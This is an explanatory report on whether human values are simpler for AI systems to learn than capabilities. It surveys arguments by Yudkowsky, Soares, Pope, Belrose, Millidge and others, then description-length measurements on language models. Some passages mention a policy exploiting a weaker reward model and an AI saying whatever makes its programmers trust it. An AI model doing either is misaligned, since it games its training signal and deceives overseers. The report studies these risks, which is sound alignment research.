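# What "simpler to learn" means when human values are compared with AI capabilities

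## What is being claimed, and what a comparison has to fix

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Capability is the ability to bring about a specified result, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse, and much of the argument over how dangerous advanced AI will be is about whether alignment keeps up as capability grows. Some writers hold that human values are simpler for a machine to learn than general capabilities, so alignment should keep up. Others expect capability to grow faster than alignment. Both groups use terms like "simple", "easy" and "generalises further", but they have often measured different things: bits, examples, computing power, parts of a network, or the order in which machines pass tests.

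### How a language model gets its skills and its judgement

The argument is about machine learning in general, but most of its evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two main stages.

In pre-training, the network receives passages from a very large body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Gradient descent, a standard optimisation procedure, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more probable. Repeating this many times produces a pre-trained model. People write constantly about what they admire, resent and forgive, so a network that predicts such writing well must somehow represent which outcomes and actions people would judge good or bad, even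 though nobody has taught it ethics as a subject. This report calls these representations value concepts.

Fine-tuning is further training towards a particular behaviour, usually on far less data. The method that matters most here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences and give any answer a score. They then adjust the language model, called the "policy" in this role, to produce answers with higher scores. Much of the dispute grew out of this split between the model that scores answers and the model that produces them.

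A learner generalises when it does well on cases unlike the ones it trained on. The claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities means that, as a system moves into unfamiliar situations, its good conduct will last at least as long as its competence. The claim that values are simpler to learn is slightly different, because it concerns how hard something is to acquire, not how well it lasts when conditions change. Simple rules often hold up better in new conditions than complicated ones, which is why writers move from one claim to the other, but a person can accept that values are simpler to learn and still doubt that alignment generalises further.

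### The pessimists' claim and the replies to it

The pessimistic claim came first. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims that capabilities generalise further than alignment once they begin to generalise far. His colleague Nate Soares argues that this happens because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. Those lessons draw learners towards general ability but leave open what they use it for, and nothing comparable pulls that purpose towards the one people intended. On this view, a system's abilities will at some point leap far beyond its training in a "sharp left turn", and the good conduct that training produced will not carry over.

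Soares relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, and hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough until people became clever enough to invent condoms. Becoming cleverer never made them care about reproductive fitness as such. He also discounts evidence his opponents would later cite, saying that a language model's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions is "not much evidence either way" about how hard alignment is.

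Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose took the other side in "AI is easy to control", an essay of late 2023. Pope had won a $50,000 first prize that September for an essay against the sharp left turn, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, and says he is much more pessimistic.

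Pope and Belrose's essay has a short passage on values, which a critic quotes in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. They argue that values "cannot be very complex" because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them. Science can become more complex because specialists divide the labour, but values have to be simple enough for children to learn within a few years. Pope and Belrose expect an AI to learn morality early for the same reason, and they think that an AI which learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful.

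That argument treats three claims as one: that values can be stated briefly, that they take few years of experience to learn, and that they come early in the order of learning. Each could be true without the others. For example, nearly every child learns a native language in a few years, but a language is not simple to describe.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out a longer case in 2024. He started from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on RLHF, that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy. He reasoned that if this is true in general, the pessimists have it backwards. His five arguments do not all rely on the same measure.

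1. Reward models are often small additions on top of a large model, and they work well without much effort going into them. This counts representational dimension, the number of directions or free parameters in a network that it takes to read out or change a behaviour.
2. A judge in doubt can assume that an outcome is bad and lose little, whereas an agent in doubt has to explore and hedge in exactly the right way. This turns on how strict the standard is. The nearest measure is sample complexity, the number of examples that suffices to bring errors down to a given level.
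3. Verifying a proof takes far less calculation than finding one. This counts compute.
4. People get into trouble because they do not know what they want or cannot get it, and seldom because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. This is an informal tally of human errors, closest in kind to a test score.
5. Young children know what they want well before they can bring it about. This counts order of arrival, which in AI research usually appears as benchmark saturation: the point at which the best systems score so high on a test that it no longer separates them.

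Outside the list, he adds that values are computationally simple and that text about them is plentiful because people love discussing them, so a model learns them in pre-training with little extra effort. "Computationally simple" suggests a short description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. The claim about plentiful text again concerns examples.

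Millidge does not think this settles alignment. Someone still has to decide which values to instil, and he is unsure how training puts values into the part of an agent that acts from habit and does not plan. He also concedes that if developers optimise a policy hard against a reward model with much less representational power, the policy can find bad answers that score well. A reward model can be reliable on ordinary cases and still fail under this kind of optimisation.

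### Four things a comparison has to fix

All these claims have the form "learning this costs less than learning that". Such a sentence has no definite meaning until someone settles what the learner learns, what it already has at the start, how good is good enough, and which resource to count. A little notation helps. Write C(T, s | M) for the least amount of some resource that takes a learner from starting point M to a target score s on target T. The claim that values are simpler then reads:

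C(values, s₁ | M) < C(skills, s₂ | M)

Both sides use the same resource and starting point but different tests, and the notation does not specify when s₁ and s₂ are equally demanding.

A comparison first has to specify what is being learned. In RLHF, the reward model learns the preferences of adults, not the innate drives that evolution gave humans. Pope and Belrose emphasize how simple those drives are, and Byrnes agrees that they are simple next to a large trained network. He guesses that the part related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what the lines are. But adult preferences may not be as simple as the drives. Byrnes's example is laughter. He suspects that the innate drive is a matter of hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, which is very different from an adult's sense of humour, so a short description of the drive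 would not provide a short description of the humour.

The starting point matters at least as much. Children learn their society's values in a few years, but they do not start from nothing. The critic in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* imagines raising an alien child that naturally associates goodness with sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach such a child to speak our language without making it lose interest in pebbles. The years a human child takes therefore reflect C(values, s | human infant), which is how hard values are to learn given human nature, and a machine does not start with human nature.

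A language model has a different advantage, since it has read an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Millidge's "mostly for free" is a claim about how much learning remains after pre-training, and it would not carry over unchanged to a system that learned some other way. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn more as brains do, by continual trial, reward and planning, and he thinks evidence from language models is worthless for them. Belrose, replying to Byrnes, denies that the case depends on AI resembling a language model. She says it depends on developers being able to adjust the system's internals directly, which they could do with many designs. Her reply supports the claim that such systems would be controllable. It gives less support to the claim that they would learn value concepts easily, because that part of the argument depends on what the system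 has read.

A comparison has to specify how well something must be learned. Many skills are useful even when imperfect, and a coding assistant that succeeds nineteen times in twenty saves a lot of work. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is true of values. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn against reading an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time as one that is 95 per cent nice. They imagine a superintelligence that has almost all human values and lacks only a preference for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats for ever. They do not think this outcome plausible, but the example implies that values must be learned almost perfectly, at least by a system with that much power. Anyone who accepts that standard can agree that everyday morality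 is easy to learn and still deny that human values are easy to learn well enough.

Millidge's second argument instead relaxes the standard by allowing the judge any number of false alarms. But a judge that calls every outcome bad would avoid approving a catastrophe only because it approves nothing. A usable standard has to limit both false alarms and missed dangers, and limiting false alarms brings back some of the difficulty that caution removed.

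A comparison also has to fix which resource is being measured, because a target that needs little of one resource may need a lot of another. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. It fits in a few pages of code, but no computer could ever finish running it. A telephone directory is the opposite case. It takes many bits to specify, because nothing about a person's name predicts the number, but looking up an entry takes almost no calculation. Chess is therefore simpler than the directory by description length but more complex by compute. So when one writer calls values simple because a child can learn them and another calls them complex because a full specification would be long, they may both be right.

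### Judging, adopting and producing

"Learn" is the most ambiguous word in the dispute, because learning values can mean coming to judge by them or coming to be moved by them. Soares (2023), *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, written after only skimming the essay, accuses Pope and Belrose of confusing "AI will be able to figure out what humans want" with "AI will care". Soares thinks the first is obvious and the second is the hard part.

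Pope answered in the comments that this misread them. He said their argument was about the order in which a system learns concepts and how easily it comes to base decisions on them. In his view, human values are easy features to "learn / internalize / hook up to decision making", so a system on any natural path of growth becomes aligned before it becomes able to destroy civilisation. Another commenter replied that the essay's examples all showed a system making moral judgements or grasping a simple moral rule, and that none showed a system caring. A further participant thought this too strict, because GPT-4 does what users ask as well as showing that it understands the request, and we would count a stranger's help as some evidence of goodwill. He did not call the evidence strong, and he allowed that later systems might be much harder to align.

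There are three separate targets: judging outcomes, which is recognising a good one when it comes up; adopting values, which is acting on value concepts as goals; and producing outcomes, which is bringing them about. *Safe AI and moral AI* distinguishes the first two in its definition of what a moral AI would need. One condition is that the system has a way to work out, at least approximately, how choiceworthy a given action is in its context. A separate condition, "guidance", is that these verdicts largely steer what the system does, so that it is very unlikely to choose an action it rates as terrible. A system could satisfy the first condition perfectly and fail the second.

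So Pope needs adopting human values to be easy for a system that already has the concepts. Whether it is remains open, even among people who agree about the concepts. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's post, grants that AI systems should have little difficulty faithfully imitating human value judgements. But he doubts that training would make a system care about people's happiness any more readily than about something that accompanied it during training, such as a press of the thumbs-up button. To him, both seem about equally simple for a system that already knows a lot about the world.

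Adoption aside, the judging and producing targets apply to skills as well as to values, which gives four cells.

| | Values | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging** | Telling whether a plan is ethically acceptable | Checking whether a proof is correct |
| **Producing** | Bringing about an outcome that people would judge good | Writing a correct proof, or code that works |

Millidge mostly compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. He sets the ease of recognising a good situation against the difficulty of steering the world into a chosen state, which changes both the row and the column. Suppose judging takes one unit of some resource and producing takes ten, for values and skills alike. Comparing the two corners would then make values seem to need a tenth as much of the resource as skills, and the entire gap would come from the difference between judging and producing.

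A matched comparison stays in one row, where the answer is much less obvious. Judging a plan's ethics could be easier or harder to learn than checking a proof. Everyday moral judgement may be easy for a model trained on a large body of human opinion, while checking a long proof requires care at every step. But a formal proof-checker settles each step by fixed rules, and nobody has rules like that for ethics. In the bottom row, values can hardly be simpler to learn, because bringing about a good outcome takes both the skill to bring about an outcome and the judgement to pick the right one.

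The top-left cell is also less clear-cut than it looks. To judge a plan, a system has to foresee what the plan would do and then evaluate that. Pope and Belrose point out that language models can already assess complex actions that a superintelligence might take. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* replies that the models can evaluate the consequences people present to them, but that seeing all the consequences of a superhuman plan takes intelligence as well as an understanding of what humans would say. If that is right, part of the difficulty of judging plans is a matter of capability. That part grows with the power of the systems whose plans need judging, and it doesn't shrink if value concepts are easy to learn.

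There is still a fair defence of the corner-to-corner comparison. A person worried about safety may not care whether ethics is simpler than mathematics in the abstract, but may want to know whether machines will be able to recognise a catastrophe before they can cause one. That question does compare judging values with producing results. Pope's argument about learning order is of this kind. It also needs the adoption step to hold, and it needs a measure of when each ability is learned. Counting the bits or parameters each takes would not be enough, because the ability that takes fewer is not always learned first.

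Each of the five measures in the dispute answers a question of its own.

| Measure | Question it answers | Where the dispute uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | How many bits does the shortest program that specifies the target need? | Pope and Belrose: widely shared values "cannot be very complex" |
| Sample complexity | How many examples suffice to reach a given error with a given chance of failure? | Pope and Belrose: children learn values in a few years; Millidge: text about values is plentiful |
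| Compute | How much calculation does it take to learn the target, to judge, or to produce? | Millidge: verifying a proof is easier than finding one |
| Representational dimension | How many directions or free parameters in a network does it take to read out or change the behaviour? | Millidge: reward models are small additions to a large model |
| Benchmark saturation | How early do the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them? | Millidge: children judge before they can act; Pope: aligned before dangerous |

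## Description length: how many bits it takes to specify values or skills

Pope and Belrose wrote that widely shared values "cannot be very complex", meaning that a full statement of those values would be short. Yudkowsky had argued for years that it would be long. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, defines this length exactly.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs a description of x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program does much better than listing the results. The measure applies to anything a string can describe, including proofs, trained networks, and rules that score outcomes from terrible to wonderful.

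K ignores how long the program takes to run, and no general procedure can compute K. Finding an 8,000-bit program for x shows that K(x) is at most 8,000, but a shorter one may exist. This makes "values are simple" easier to establish than "values are complex", since one short program would prove the first, while the second requires showing that none exists.

The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read y for free. A French translation of a novel takes a great many bits to describe from scratch. Given the original and a good model of both languages, it takes only the bits that record the translator's choices. The two forms fit together by a chain rule:

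K(x, y) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y)

The error in this rule grows only with the logarithm of the total description length. Knowing y lengthens the shortest description of x by at most a constant, so K(x | y) is at most K(x) plus that constant.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

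|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The length of the shortest program for an object x differs between two programming languages by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in the other if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs any object they choose. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

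Changing the description language can lengthen one description by up to c bits and shorten another by up to c, where c is the length of the interpreter between the two languages. A ranking of two descriptions by length is therefore safe only if the gap is bigger than 2c. If the interpreter takes 20,000 bits, a finding that the description of human values is 30,000 bits shorter than that of some skill could reverse in another language, but a gap of 90,000 bits could not.

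### The case that values are long

Yudkowsky gives the longest statement of the pessimistic view in *Complexity of value*, a wiki page last updated in 2016. He considers an AI that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans", so all its information about what is good must be in place when its programmers finish. He claims that such an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and that any short goal a programmer writes down is almost certainly wrong.

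Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many cultures value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, among many others, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could encode it in a page of Python. Some items could be only means to others, for example if we want freedom only because it makes us happy. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines giving more power to an agent that cares only about happiness. A weak agent might give people more freedom because that is a way it can make them happier. A powerful one would find something that works better, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. If we object to that future, we don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

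The thesis has three parts, and he argues for each separately.

**Intrinsic complexity** is the claim that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an imaginary attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After successive corrections, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer the AI receives is a fact it could not have worked out from the earlier ones, so the description has to include them all.

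**Incompressibility** is the claim that no elegant principle shortens this list of facts. Yudkowsky mentions Jeremy Bentham, who tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tried to reduce it to better compression of what we sense. His general reason for doubting such attempts is a counting argument. There are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2^79 can shrink by even ten bytes. (Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is true but far too generous. It is roughly the rate for saving ten bits.)

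The counting argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values weren't picked at random. The digits of pi also look random, but a short program can print them. So the argument is a reason to doubt each new proposal to reduce all value to one thing, but it doesn't prove that every such proposal fails.

Some participants in the online debate over the thesis go further and suggest that much of what looks like value is habit that people would drop after enough reflection, and that the remainder might have a short description. Others answer that even the simplest moral theories leave a lot to settle. A utilitarian who wants only the greatest total happiness still has to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether a program feels more pleasure when it stores a bigger number in its pleasure register, and how to compare infinitely large worlds. Specifying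 these decisions takes more bits, though probably far fewer than specifying Frankena's list.

**Fragility** is the claim that a slightly wrong description loses most of the value. Suppose that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of those bytes may achieve 0 per cent of the possible value rather than 95. Its definition could include every part of a good life except that someone must be conscious to live it. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, compares this to getting nine of a phone number's ten digits right, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

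The phone number also shows that fragility and length are different properties. Its ten digits take only about 33 bits, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph can take millions of bits and still be recognisable after losing many of them. In the notation C(values, s | M), calling values fragile means claiming that the target score s would have to be close to perfect.

### Whether finding facts is any shorter

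None of this shows that values are harder to learn than skills without a comparable estimate for skills. Yudkowsky argues that finding out facts has a simple core, because an ideal reasoner needs little more than a preference for simpler hypotheses and a rule for updating on evidence. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for finding fruit trees, avoiding poisonous snakes and noticing who was plotting against them, and the resulting ability was later good enough to work out the motions of the planets. He claims that values have no such core, so training an AI to act well on moral problems A, B and C may do nothing for a very different problem D. He adds that we should be suspicious of an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers out of nowhere, since it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

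Measured this way, values are harder, but the comparison is between a method for finding things out and a body of content. One commenter in the online debate argued that reality and values are both complex, while a process for learning about either could be simple, and asked where the symmetry breaks. Yudkowsky's exemptions seem to allow for this. His thesis covers only "non-meta" solutions, so it does not apply to an AI that asks people about ambiguous cases, or one that models what they want and acts on that. "Find out what people value" is also a method, and it might be about as short as "find out what is true". If we compared content with content, the facts of physics, history and biology would take up far more space than Frankena's list.

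Ignoring running time also shortens skills a great deal. If a short program can judge results, a slightly longer one can produce the best result by going through every candidate and keeping the one that the judge rates highest:

K(best outcome) ≤ K(judge) + K(set of possible outcomes) + c

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Every known proof is very long, but a proof can be described briefly by giving the theorem, a proof-checker and an instruction to try every string in order until one passes. A program that finds a proof therefore needs only slightly more bits than one that checks it. Millidge's point that verifying a proof is easier than finding one holds for compute but not for description length. Practical skills take somewhat more bits, because the program also has to specify what each action would lead to.

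Yudkowsky concedes that the same trick shortens the description of values. He imagines a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with about 100 states that re-runs entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it reaches one relatively similar to humanity. If a fixed program generated the species in a fixed order, about 37 bits would be enough to specify which of the hundred billion was meant. K(values), taken literally, could therefore be tiny.

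Yudkowsky rules this program out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and because making and destroying all those thinking beings would be monstrous. His thesis covers only "viable and acceptable" methods of building AI. That restriction is sensible, but it has to apply to both sides, and an ideal reasoner that weighs every hypothesis against every piece of evidence is just as far beyond any real computer. Once running time counts, nobody knows how long the shortest workable program for general intelligence is. The evolutionary story is evidence that one set of abilities generalized very far, but it doesn't show how many bits those abilities take.

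### Replies that shorten the description of values

People are born with some innate drives, not with all of Frankena's list, and learn the rest. One commenter guessed that the hard-coded part is fewer than 1,000 items, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a very fuzzy face detector. If one such detector took 10,000 bits, which is an invented figure, a hundred would take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Byrnes similarly guessed that compassion would take a few hundred lines of pseudocode. The commenter still thought that competence has the simpler core, but that the difference is too small to explain why alignment is hard. In the commenter's view, the bigger problem is that almost any complicated long-term reward teaches competence, while very few rewards teach alignment.

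As in Byrnes's example of laughter, though, a short description of the drives is not a short description of what adults value, and the bits in an adult's decades of experience have to be counted somewhere:

K(adult values) ≤ K(drives) + K(learning rule) + K(a lifetime's experience) + c

Programmers who hard-coded only the drives would be relying on the world to supply the rest, and on the machine having something like a human upbringing.

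A lower standard also shortens the description. One participant asked how long a guide would have to be for alien zookeepers, who already understand life on Earth at the level of biochemistry, to keep most of the humans in their care alive. The participant guessed a single textbook, perhaps only a long chapter. Another put it somewhere between kilobytes and megabytes. Both figures are conditional lengths, since they assume the zookeepers' existing science and intelligence. But hardly anyone would call life in a well-run zoo a good outcome, and the first participant thought that the description grows quickly as the standard rises, estimating that roughly half of any general library is in effect about how to make humans happy.

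The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx goes after the claim of irreducible complexity itself. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that most of what we value follows from other things we value, so a machine can work it out. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from things nearly everyone cares about, such as health. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

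V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value over x and its alternative if o happens, minus the same quantity if o does not happen. Suppose someone rates having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts the risk of flu from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. The vaccine has no value in itself, so V(vaccinated) = −10 − (−40) = 30. A machine given the person's beliefs and their dislike of flu could calculate this without observing whether they get vaccinated.

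This means nobody needs to store a value for every possible outcome, because a description of r, together with the person's model of the world, generates the whole table. De Font-Reaulx concludes that the claim of irreducible complexity is false, but his argument leaves open how long r is. It could still be long, since Frankena's list is supposed to contain only things that people value for their own sake, and Yudkowsky's test with the powerful happiness-seeker is designed to catch any that are merely means. De Font-Reaulx does show that the messiness of everyday preferences (he lists fast cars, burgers, free speech and goals for Liverpool) is weak evidence that r is long, because many of them could come from a few basic preferences combined with a complicated world.

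Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, accepts that values are complex but questions whether complex values must lead to complex outcomes. His example is an alien who has every ordinary human value plus a much stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While the alien is unable to do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If he hands his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up very simple, though his values are at least as complex as ours.

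Dai suspects that something similar may be true of us. Most of our desires stop growing once we have enough, and perhaps only a few would still want more if we had a galaxy's resources. Those few would largely decide what the future looked like. An AI with only those values might then get us almost everything we want, and its description could be much shorter. Other participants pointed out that the reverse also happens, since the simple goal of winning at Go leads to very complicated play.

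Dai notes that his shortcut assumes values add up. The disagreement with Yudkowsky over fragility depends on the same assumption. If a good future depends on twenty things and each contributes a twentieth of the total value, leaving one out loses 5 per cent. If the total is their product, leaving one out loses everything, as in the example of the missing conscious observer. Human values probably contain both patterns, and nobody has measured the mix. Dai warned that underestimating the complexity of our values is arguably the greater danger.

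### What changes when the world model comes free

Most of these replies assume the learner starts with some information. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a world model, W, takes 10^12 bits to describe. Given W, value concepts take another 10^4 bits, and some advanced skill, in a form that runs at a useful speed, takes another 10^5. Suppose also that the general rule for learning facts, Yudkowsky's simple core, takes 10^3 bits.

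| What the comparison counts | Values | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value concepts from scratch, against the bare rule for learning facts | at least 10^4 bits | 10^3 bits | Values at least ten times longer |
| A system with W and the values, against a system with W and the skill | 10^12 + 10^4 bits | 10^12 + 10^5 bits | Equal to within one part in ten million |
| Value concepts given W, against the skill given W | 10^4 bits | 10^5 bits | Values ten times shorter |

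The entry "at least 10^4" follows from the rule that free information never lengthens a description by more than a constant. The middle row follows from the chain rule, whose error here is about 40 bits. All three rows describe the same values and the same world. Yudkowsky's argument is about the top row, and Millidge's remark that values come "mostly for free" after pre-training is about the bottom one. The middle row helps decide almost nothing, because the world model is far larger than either quantity in dispute.

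Description lengths are invariant only up to a constant, so small gaps may depend on the choice of programming language. With a 20,000-bit interpreter, changing languages could reverse the order in the top row, where the gap may be no more than 9,000 bits, but not in the bottom row, where it is 90,000 bits. If values did fit into 1,000 bytes, the choice of language could affect the comparison more than the content of the values.

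The bottom row applies to a developer who already has a pre-trained language model, and researchers have begun to estimate such conditional lengths by experiment. The figure for values depends on what W contains. A model of the world trained only on telescope images would have no concepts of promises, embarrassment or grief, so the bits needed to specify them would move back into the values column. Adopting the value concepts as goals may also take further bits, which the bottom row does not include.

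### Why the shortest explanation of behaviour does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if W includes a perfect model of what people do, a machine cannot extract their values by looking for the simplest explanation of the behaviour. They describe a person with three objects. The policy π gives the action the person takes in each situation. The reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner p turns R into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

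Without further assumptions, any reward function R can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs the policy π. So whatever a machine does to help, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

Problems of this sort usually go away once one prefers simpler explanations, but this one does not. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can recover π by applying p to R, so no pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because each needs only π and a few lines of code:

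- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and always picks the worst option.

When a chess beginner carelessly loses her queen, we would say that she wants to win and plays badly. Her move is equally consistent with wanting to lose the queen and playing flawlessly, or with wanting to lose the game and planning backwards. The last explanation is the true one with both the wants and the planner reversed. Reversing them takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two explanations have nearly the same length.

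These results hold for any language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or picking the highest-scoring action. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation we would endorse is longer than the absurd ones. It has to include the details of human bias, for instance that an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify a standard for judging rationality, and these standards differ across cultures and sometimes within one person from day to day. Even if this conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity would not pick out the right explanation, because the absurd ones would be at least as short.

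The result counts less against the claim that machines can easily learn value concepts. Saying "that was cruel" is a behaviour, so it is part of the policy π. A machine that predicts behaviour perfectly also predicts such verdicts, and K(verdicts | π) is close to zero. But π does not determine which verdicts and actions are mistakes. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. An AI that modelled him perfectly would still need a rule for deciding whether to fetch his cigarettes.

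Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions. They infer that people share some of them, since we often agree about who is being irrational, and they hope that a small set would be enough for a machine. Without such assumptions, a machine that settled on the perfect-planner explanation would conclude that the beginner meant to lose her queen, and would help her lose the next one. Nobody has counted how many bits it takes to specify these assumptions.

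## Description length measured on pre-trained language models

Nobody has counted the bits it takes to give a pre-trained model human values, but researchers have estimated the number for some ordinary skills. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information three openly available language models need to solve school mathematics problems, translate English into French and follow formatting instructions. The hypothesis in the title is that a language model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that later training mostly brings this knowledge to the surface. "Alignment" here means turning a raw model into a usable assistant, which the researchers call "adapting" a model to a task to avoid confusion with AI safety.

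### Task complexity

Kolmogorov complexity concerns one fixed object and allows no errors. A skill has to cope with inputs that nobody has listed in advance, and it can be useful while imperfect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution that fixes how often each input comes up, and a scoring function that grades any output for any input. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, the outputs are pieces of text, and the grade is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program P has a score equal to its average grade:

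score(P) = E[grade(x, P(x))], with x drawn from the input distribution

Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score s:

C(T, s) = min { length of P : score(P) ≥ s }

When s is 90 per cent, C(T, s) is the length of the shortest program that gets nine in ten problems right. The program has to contain everything it uses, including knowledge of English, so it is probably very long. The conditional version, C(T, s | M), lets the program read the weights of a model M without counting them toward its length.

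Raising the target score s can never shorten the shortest program that reaches it, because any program that scores 90 per cent also meets a target of 80. Each task therefore has a curve of program length against score. The researchers found no principled cutoff for a "short" program or a "good enough" score, so they report the whole curve. Some critics of the hypothesis, such as Raghavendra and co-authors, had pointed out that scores often keep rising with more fine-tuning. A curve can accommodate that finding, because high targets can require much longer programs than modest ones.

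The difference between C(T, s) and C(T, s | M) would show how much M contains about the task, but nobody can measure it. Estimating C(T, s) means finding a short program that does mathematics without any language model. The obvious fallback is to store M along with the short program that uses it, but this gives the same bound, roughly the size of M, for every task.

Like K, the conditional length cannot be computed in general. Finding the shortest program would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Researchers can only measure the programs they find, whose lengths are upper bounds on the true length.

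### Turning examples, weights and prompts into programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of a Python script plus any data it loads. They treat Python's libraries as part of the machine, so the code for running a neural network adds nothing to the length. Someone could cheat by hiding a solution in a library, but the researchers say they did not. They build programs in three ways.

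One type of program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions. Arithmetic coding compresses the examples by storing each word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 takes 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10, so less probable examples take more bits. For SmolLM3, the smallest model, the full set of 395,000 mathematics examples takes about 3 × 10^7 bits, or 76 bits each.

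Another type contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. The researchers train the adapter beforehand and store it, at 16 bits per number in the simplest version. The remaining type leaves the model's weights unchanged and contains only a prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. They compress the prompt in the same way as training data.

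Only the finished program counts towards the length, not the work of finding it. An adapter found through days of training takes no more bits to describe than if somebody had guessed it.

### What the programs cost

The three models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; FLORES, a translation test scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation; and IFEval, which adds rules such as "use only lowercase" to ordinary requests and uses a program to check whether the responses follow them.

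| Model | Test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 × 10^6 bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 × 10^6 bits | 67.6% (highest found) |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 2.5 × 10^7 bits | 68.5% (highest found) |
| Olmo3 7B | FLORES | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 5 × 10^10 bits | 58.4% (highest found) |
| SmolLM3 3B | IFEval | a little over 10^7 bits | 49.6% (highest found) |

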